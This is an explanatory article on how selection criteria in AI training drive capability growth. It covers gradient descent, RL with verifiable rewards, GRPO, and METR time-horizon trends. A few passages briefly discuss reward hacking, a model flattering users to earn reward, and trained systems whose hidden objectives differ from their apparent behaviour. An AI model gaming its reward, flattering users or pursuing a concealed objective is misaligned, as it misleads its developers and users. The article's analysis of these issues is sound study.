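# How selection criteria drive capability growth in AI and shape what AI systems become

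## What is a selection criterion, and how does training use one?

In machine learning, a selection criterion is the rule that determines which variants, behaviours or systems a process keeps or strengthens. Nearly all of today's AI is produced by such processes. A chatbot or coding assistant runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, rather than engineers setting them by hand. It starts with nearly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score. Developers choose the score, then test the finished network to find out what it can do and much of how it behaves.

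The choice of score affects how fast abilities grow, because some scores are exact and take very little computation, while others take a human expert a week. It also affects what kind of system training produces, which may not be the kind its developers intended.

### Variation, a criterion and retention

The logic of selection is older than computing. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation. Inheritance can work by any mechanism, genetic or cultural, and resources don't have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than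 the other.

Selection in AI requires the same three things: variation among candidates, a criterion that ranks them, and a way to retain what scored well. Retention lets the next round start from earlier gains, so they can accumulate.

A process's selection pressure is how strongly it favours high scorers over low scorers. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA molecules copying in a test tube. The ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes when the mixture contained a copying inhibitor, and a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by about 35 to one after twenty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant was fitter by the criterion of copying speed only when the inhibitor was present.

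### Where AI development selects

At least five processes in AI development fit the description, and they run at very different speeds.

| Process | What varies | What earns the score | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on prediction error | Possible small changes to the weights | Probability given to the text that actually came next | Every batch of text, many thousands of times in a run |
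| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at a task | A reward for each attempt | Every batch of attempts |
| Search over programs | Edited copies of a program | The result of running each copy | Every candidate, in seconds to hours |
| Release decisions | Finished versions of a model | Test results, cost, staff judgement | Every few weeks or months |
| The market | Competing products | Usefulness, price, habit | Daily purchases, which reach the next model months later |

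Pretraining, the first phase of training, uses prediction as its selection criterion. The network reads the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. This loss is an example of an objective, which is a selection criterion written as a number that training raises or lowers.

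In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, and the model generates variation by attempting the same task several times. In long tasks, it is hard to tell which actions contributed to the reward, because an early action may lead to reward only much later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that training strengthens each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later rewards counting for less.

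For a coding task, the reward can come from a program that runs tests on the model's code. No such program exists for a task like "write a kind reply to this customer", and people rate far too slowly to score every attempt. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and then scores the first model's attempts. The resulting reward is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the designers want. It is two steps removed from actual kindness, because the reward model only predicts human ratings, and those ratings are themselves a proxy for kindness.

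Program search is the closest of the five to breeding. A language model or a random procedure edits a program, a computer runs the edited versions, and the best ones become the starting points for further edits.

Release decisions and the market select much less precisely than training does. A company that picks one of eight candidate versions supplies at most three yes-or-no answers' worth of information, whereas one training step adjusts billions of weights. These slow processes still matter because they act on traits that no training score measured. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accounts for them in a single calculation. It starts with a cognitive pattern inside a model, such as a motivation, works out which actions the pattern would produce, and traces how far those actions lead to the pattern having influence once the model is in use. A pattern can gain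 influence by earning high reward or by passing the developers' checks before release. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this approach leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations can arise, so it is better treated as a way to organise hypotheses than as a forecast.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

The method behind most training is gradient descent. Write $x$ for the weights and $U(x)$ for the loss. Each step is

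$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \nabla U(x)$$

where $\nabla U$, the gradient, is a list with one entry per weight giving how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list, billions of entries long, for roughly the cost of a few ordinary runs of the network. So training calculates the direction of improvement. Evolution has no access to that direction: mutations arise without regard to whether they help, and each organism lives or dies as a package.

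One commenter on the essay *Optimisation* objects that gradient descent isn't selection, because it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Taken literally, this is correct. Another commenter replies that each step amounts to choosing among all the small steps available, based on the loss. A version of this reply has a mathematical basis.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, took a single network and added a small random number, of variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight. If the loss did not rise, they kept the change. If it rose by $\Delta U$, they kept the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stricter test. They proved that in the limit of small mutations, even without a population of networks, the network's average path is exactly gradient descent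 with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. In the strictest version, which rejects every change that raises the loss, the network still moves down the gradient on average, but its step size no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

The result holds exactly only for vanishingly small mutations, and a single run is noisy. Whitelam and colleagues exclude schemes in which populations of networks exchange information or in which mutations alter a network's layout. Biological mutation also makes some changes far more likely than others, which would cause the path to deviate from the true gradient.

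The practical difference is cost. A random mutation of a billion weights, once tested, yields one number about how good the whole bundle was. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, get round this by averaging over many mutations. The update in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) is

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\big(r_1\epsilon_1 + r_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + r_N\epsilon_N\big)$$

As before, $x$ is the weights and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The number of random changes tried is $N$, the first change is $\epsilon_1$, and $r_1$ is the reward of the model with that change applied, rescaled against the rewards of the others. The update moves the weights towards changes that scored well and away from changes that scored badly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from using this approach for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model,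 on models with billions of weights. Pretraining is harder because, according to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), it needs a very large $N$.

So the comparison with evolution is a poor guide to speed, but a better guide to what kind of system training produces. Evolution and training both work step by step with little or no foresight, and both strengthen whatever scored well without any record of why. *Genes did misalignment first* uses this parallel to draw lessons about AI from the products of natural selection. People, for example, use contraception even though evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants.

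### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question with either A or B, and at first gives A with probability $p = 0.2$. An automatic checker awards one point for A and nothing for B. A single weight $\theta$ sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

The expected reward is just $p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate of 4, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 4\,p(1-p)$$

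At the start the slope is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so $\theta$ rises by 0.64, from −1.39 to −0.75, and $p$ becomes 0.32. Four more updates raise $p$ to 0.53, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.91, so after five steps the answer that was unusual at the start has become the usual one.

In real training, the expected reward is unknown, so the algorithm estimates its slope from samples. In this example, $\theta$ goes up by $4(1-p)$ each time the model gives A and doesn't change when it gives B. The average change is the same as the one the exact slope would give.

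How fast $p$ rises depends on $p(1-p)$, the variation in the model's answers. Progress is fastest when the two answers are equally likely and slows as $p$ approaches one. Had $p$ started at one in a billion, the model would almost never have produced A, and the checker would have had almost nothing to reward. Selection pressure depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. If B earned 0.9 points instead of none, the same five updates would raise $p$ only from 0.20 to 0.26.

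The update would be the same whether A earned the point for being correct, for being longer, or for flattering the user.

### The criterion, the designers' goal and the system's goal

It is easy to slide from "we trained it on X" to "we wanted X" to "it wants X". These are three separate claims.

Even in pretraining, the training objective differs from what developers want. The AI developer Anthropic points out that developers do not ultimately want a text predictor. They train on prediction because predicting well requires rich cognitive patterns. For example, a network can better continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 if it can multiply. The objective here is a means to abilities that it does not specify. With other proxies, the gap between the objective and what developers want does harm, as when a model gets a high score in a way its designers never intended.

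The third claim is about the trained system, and the score is weak evidence for it. *Optimisation* contrasts bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who breaks into a secure computer. Both get past a defence, but the hacker predicted what would work and did it on purpose, while the bacteria are descended from the ones that survived. Someone who mistakes the bacteria's kind of competence for the hacker's will expect it to carry over to new situations better than it does. The distinction is not sharp, because selection can also produce creatures that predict and plan, including humans.

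An assistant trained on a reward model's scores could, in principle, care about helping people, about their approval, or about the score itself, or it could have nothing that should be called a goal. As long as all of these lead to the same answers in training, the criterion cannot distinguish between them. *From personas to intentions* makes the general point that two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and still differ in the objective they pursue. Whether trained systems adopt the criterion as a goal remains disputed, and the definition of selection does not settle it.

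### Time horizon: a measure of ability

To ask whether selection makes abilities grow quickly, one needs a scale that weak and strong systems can share. Ordinary test scores do badly at this, because they stop at 100%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. (An agent is a model equipped with tools and able to act over many steps.)

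For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, all of which a program could score. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took people seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code took 8 hours. The team timed skilled professionals in over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task.

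AI agents then attempt each task, typically eight times. For each agent, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) derives the 80% horizon as $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta = 0.86$ has a 77% chance of success on a half-hour task, a 23% chance on an eight-hour task, and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon is typically about five times the 80% horizon.

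A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the work, who can be much slower than those who know it well. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

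The estimates are rough, especially near the top of the scale. The enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Of its 228 tasks, 29% had no usable human timing and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR thinks the choice of tasks alone often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking account of failed human attempts, which the original method discards, raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

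The same proportional increase in time horizon can also mean different gains in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The earlier horizons were measured entirely on tasks that a program can score, which are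 also the tasks developers can most easily train on.

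## Why can selection make performance grow exponentially?

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading AI agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Selection alone can't produce exponential growth, because it only spreads the best existing candidate and stops once that candidate has taken over. Growth continues only if new candidates keep arriving, and it is exponential only if either improvements stay as easy to find as they were at the start or the effort spent looking for them keeps growing. Whether progress looks exponential or almost flat also depends on the scale used to measure it.

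### What selection does by itself

Replicator dynamics is the standard mathematical model of selection among types that copy themselves. If type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and leaves $w_i$ copies per round, its share in the next round is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average number of copies across the population. Take two types, one leaving 1 copy per round and the other 1.1. Dividing one share by the other cancels $\bar w$, so the odds in favour of the better type multiply by 1.1 every round. If it starts at 1% of the population, its odds are 1 to 99, and it needs $\ln 99/\ln 1.1 \approx 48$ rounds to reach 50%. Another 48 rounds take it to 99%.

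At first the better type's share grows by almost 10% a round, which is exponential growth. But the average $\bar w$ only rises from 1.001 towards its maximum of 1.1. Its rise each round equals the variance of $w$ divided by $\bar w$. With these two types, the variance is $0.01\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the better type's share. So the average rises by 0.0024 in a round when the types are equally common, and by only 0.0001 when either one makes up 99%. The same factor, $p(1-p)$, determined how fast the model in the earlier example learned to answer A instead of B.

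Reinforcement learning with an automatic check has a similar ceiling. In a widely used method called GRPO, each update favours attempts that score above the model's average on the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success rises above that of the starting model and then settles at a fixed point.

The geneticist Ronald Fisher published the general result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) states that the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the variation that comes from summing the effects of separate genes, which parents pass on more dependably than the effects of particular gene combinations.

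The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection, so average fitness can still fall. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which selfish individuals always out-reproduce their neighbours. Selection spreads selfishness, the social environment gets worse, and everyone ends up with fewer offspring.

Animal and plant breeders use a related formula, the breeder's equation:

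$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the fraction of the trait's variance that is additive genetic variance. Suppose a flock of hens averages 200 eggs a year and a farmer breeds from birds that average 240. If $h^2$ is 0.25, the next generation averages 210. If the hens are genetically identical, the best layers still beat the average, perhaps because they had better feed, but their daughters don't. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* formally derives that $R$ is zero when there is no genetic variance, even if $S$ is large.

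Gains in real breeding experiments do slow, though not always because variation has run out. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that most of its maize lines selected for late flowering responded strongly at first but hardly at all after the sixth generation. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* reports that mice bred for longer shinbones were still responding to selection at generation 17, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation, and the expected limit was around generation 90. Other mouse lines, bred for wheel running or nest building, stopped improving at generations 20 to 25, possibly because opposing selection had come to offset the breeders' selection.

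### Why keeping only improvements gives diminishing returns

Now suppose new variants never run out. If each success improved performance by the same percentage, and successes kept coming at the same rate, that alone would make performance grow exponentially. But successes become rarer as the design gets better, because fewer changes improve on it.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this into a model of falling costs. In the simplest version, a technology has one component with a cost $c$ between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range, and the inventor keeps it only if it is lower. The chance of success is therefore $c$, and a success lowers the cost by $c/2$ on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected change per attempt:

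$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -\frac{c}{2}\times c = -\frac{c^2}{2}$$

Starting from $c = 1$, this gives $c = 2/(2+t)$ after $t$ attempts. The exact average is $1/(1+t)$, which has the same shape but is about half as large for big $t$. The average cost reaches 0.1 after 9 attempts, 0.01 after 99, and 0.001 after 999. Each success halves the cost on average, so the cost falls exponentially with the number of *successes*. But successes become rarer as fast as the cost falls, so the cost follows a power law in the number of attempts.

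Most technologies have many parts, and changing one part affects others. In the full model, each change redraws the costs of $d$ connected components at once, and the inventor accepts it only if their total falls. That is harder, because several random draws have to come out well together. The cost then follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -K c^{\gamma d+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

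for large $t$, where $K$ is a constant and $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With $\gamma d = 1$, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. With $\gamma d = 3$, doubling it lowers the cost by only about 20%, and a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many attempts. When some components have more connections than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually dominates the cost, and progress can come as long plateaus broken by sudden drops.

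The inventor in this model learns nothing from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better, and gradient descent does, because it calculates which way to adjust the parameters. So there is no reason to expect AI training to have the same exponent. The explanation for diminishing returns applies to AI more easily, because it assumes only that good designs are harder to improve than bad ones.

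### Sahal's result: growing effort makes a power law exponential

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubled. This is a power law in experience. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what follows if experience itself grows exponentially. Write $E$ for cumulative effort or production, and substitute:

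$$c \propto E^{-\alpha}, \quad E \propto e^{rt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \propto e^{-\alpha r t}$$

With $\alpha = 1/3$ and effort doubling every year, the cost falls by 21% a year and halves every three years. Returns to effort diminish throughout, but effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Sahal's result on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A power law in production forecast costs best, and an exponential in time did almost as well. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the cumulative payload launched, or about 21% per doubling.

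Data like these can't show that effort caused the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two laws describe the same curve when experience grows at a constant rate. They can be told apart only if production growth fluctuates a lot, and it usually doesn't. Falling prices can also cause production to rise, since people buy more.

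Language models fit the same pattern. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, show diminishing returns on next-token loss. The usual form is

$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-a}$$

where $C$ is compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and $A$ and $a$ are constants. $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however good the model gets, because no one can predict text perfectly. To take made-up numbers, let $a$ be 0.1 and let compute grow fourfold every year. The removable part of the loss then falls by 13% a year and halves about every five years. That is exponential progress, but on a graph of the loss it would look like a line flattening out.

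### How long tasks amplify small gains

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% horizon:

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The horizon is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times longer because it removes nine tenths of the errors. If the error rate per step falls by a constant percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that a slowdown on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks models can finish. Linking compute to the horizon this way assumes that lower next-token loss brings proportionally fewer mistakes per step, which isn't guaranteed.

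Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, measuring length in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute, its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. If so, the 80% horizon should also be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

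### Do steps really fail independently?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption directly with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn for the model to look up and add to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of those tested, Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

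Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to read, and the rest came from the model's own earlier mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to making more mistakes when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem.

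One mistake also doesn't always ruin a task, because an agent can recover from it. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they found that an early version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Better recovery can extend a horizon as much as better accuracy can. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none.

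In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-a t^k}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $a$ sets the overall failure rate, and $k = 1$ gives Ord's original model. The estimate of $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and it was 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

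*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The failure rate within each task is constant, but the rate averaged over all tasks falls from 0.38 per hour at the start to 0.07 by the tenth hour, because almost all the runs that survive that long are on the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

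Zhao also compared the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. Two small open models calculated chains of numbers, each from the one before. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao restarted the model from the correct 24th value, its error rate on steps 25 to 48 fell to about the level of the short task. The task is artificial, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about leading agents, but the result shows that an agent can be less reliable on the same work when it is part of a longer task.

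Growth can be exponential regardless, because the horizon depends on how success falls with task length, whatever the cause. Under the flexible curve, the horizon is $(\ln 2/a)^{1/k}$, so halving $a$ multiplies it by $2^{1/k}$, which is 2 when $k = 1$, 3.2 when $k = 0.6$, and 1.4 when $k = 2$. As long as $k$ stays constant, cutting $a$ by a fixed proportion at regular intervals makes the horizon grow exponentially, and the value of $k$ affects only the doubling time. Ord reports that $k$ had changed little as models improved.

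Estimates differ widely at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. With $k = 0.6$, it is about 31 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the flexible one and, by Ord's account, gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. The data aren't yet enough to tell which is right.

### Exponential on one measure, flat on another

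Suppose the error rate per step halves every year, and steps do fail independently. Three reasonable measures of the same progress then look like this:

| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 1 | 96% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 3 | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 5 | 99.75% | 78% | 277 |
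| 6 | 99.875% | 88% | 554 |

Accuracy per step seems to stall by year 3, success on the 100-step task follows an S-curve with what looks like a sudden jump in the middle, and the horizon doubles every year throughout. None of these is the true curve, because the value of the same progress depends on the length of the task. For someone with 20-step tasks, the last year's progress raises the success rate from 95% to 98%, which they may hardly notice. For someone with a 500-step task, it raises the rate from 29% to 54%.

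Comparisons between models depend on the measure in the same way. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest chain of additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, an 18-fold difference. If their errors were independent, those results would correspond to 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per step, which would count as a tie on most tests.

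*Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that as leading developers spend exponentially more on compute, developers with small fixed budgets catch up on any bounded measure, such as accuracy, because everyone approaches the same limit. On some unbounded measures, the leaders pull further ahead forever. Many bounded measures have an unbounded counterpart, such as the horizon for accuracy per step, so the same models can support opposite conclusions about who will have access to powerful AI.

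How fast time horizons grow depends on the success rate used to define them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the usual fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers, so a model's horizon becomes the longest task at which it at least matches them. On the same data, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual one. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, so when a model's success curve is nearly parallel to the human curve, the two can cross at an absurdly long task length. The essay also circulated as *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. It acknowledges that the figures depend heavily on the human testers, and mainly warns against treating trends at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress towards human level.

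### What keeps the growth going

Selection uses up variation, so new variation has to replace what is lost. In Grafen's model, mutation adds genetic variance at a rate $\mu^2$ and selection removes it at a rate $\sigma^4/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance present and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger selection. The two balance at $\sigma^2 = \mu\tau$, so stronger selection leaves less variation. If the ideal value of the trait moves at a steady speed $\lambda$, the population lags behind it by $\lambda\tau/\mu$, and doubling $\mu$ halves the lag. Like a population without mutation, a model that gives the same answer on every attempt supplies no new variation for selection to act on.

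The score also has to be accurate, increasingly so as performance improves. If the checker in the one-component model of McNerney and colleagues wrongly accepts 1% of the changes that raise the cost, this hardly matters early on. But once the cost has fallen to 0.01, only one attempt in a hundred is a real improvement, and the checker accepts about as many bad changes. The average cost then settles at about 0.04, however many more attempts the inventor makes. A checker ten times as accurate lowers that to about 0.006.

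The time each check takes limits how many attempts can be tested. If an expert needs a week per check, they can test 52 attempts in a year, and with perfect checks the average cost falls to about 1/53. A program that checks one attempt per second can test more than 31 million in a year.

Exponential improvement also requires inputs to keep growing. In the earlier example, the technology's costs fell by 21% a year while cumulative effort doubled annually, so the latest year's effort was half of all the effort ever made. If the developers repeat that amount every year, cumulative effort after ten years is six times what it was, and the cost is 55% of its starting level. If cumulative effort had kept doubling, the cost would be 10%. The growth in effort has to come from outside the formula, and could be supplied by spending, chips or the labour of AI systems themselves.

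Finally, there must be room to improve. A model can't push its loss below $L_\infty$, for example. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that technologies often follow S-curves for this reason, with growth slowing as each one matures. Overall growth can continue for much longer if several S-curves add up, with new methods taking off as older ones level out. In that case, a smooth exponential in the past depended on a series of separate inventions, and extrapolating it assumes that more will arrive on time.

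## How does an automatic score turn into new abilities?

An automatic check only returns a score. To turn that score into a new ability, a process has to generate attempts worth checking and then store what made the good ones work. Reinforcement learning stores it in the model's weights, evolutionary search stores it in a collection of programs, and self-modifying agents store it in the code around the model.

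### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for example by running tests on code or comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely and the rest less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts at each.

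GRPO, the method mentioned earlier, expresses the comparison as an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of the correct attempts and pushes down the others, in proportion to these numbers. A single success among eight would get +2.65, whereas a success in a group with seven successes gets only +0.38, so rare successes count for most.

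Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the checker scores only the result. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Separating the useful steps from the useless ones takes many attempts.

When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its eight attempts include both successes and failures with probability

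$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 57% at $p = 0.1$, 8% at $p = 0.01$ and under 1% at $p = 0.001$. The model therefore learns mostly from problems of middling difficulty, and needs harder ones as it improves. Khatri and colleagues left out of the calculation any group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and permanently dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the level at which performance levelled off.

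### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how this kind of training scales. They fitted the model's success rate $R$ on held-out problems with a saturating curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. The model has made half the possible gain when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best recipe had a $B$ of about 2. With that value, a quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 6% of the possible gain and four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 94%, so most of the improvement happens within a sixteenfold range of compute.

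A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling, $A$, depended on the method and the model. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling.

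*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs stop well before the curve flattens, and that a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the success rate, fits these runs about as well. In maths, forecasts from either law were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit it, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. A run that is still improving therefore gives little indication of where its success rate will level off.

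Under either law, later gains take much more compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Increasing that tenfold would raise total training compute by only about a third, but another tenfold increase would more than triple it. OpenAI had already made one tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between its o1 and o3 models.

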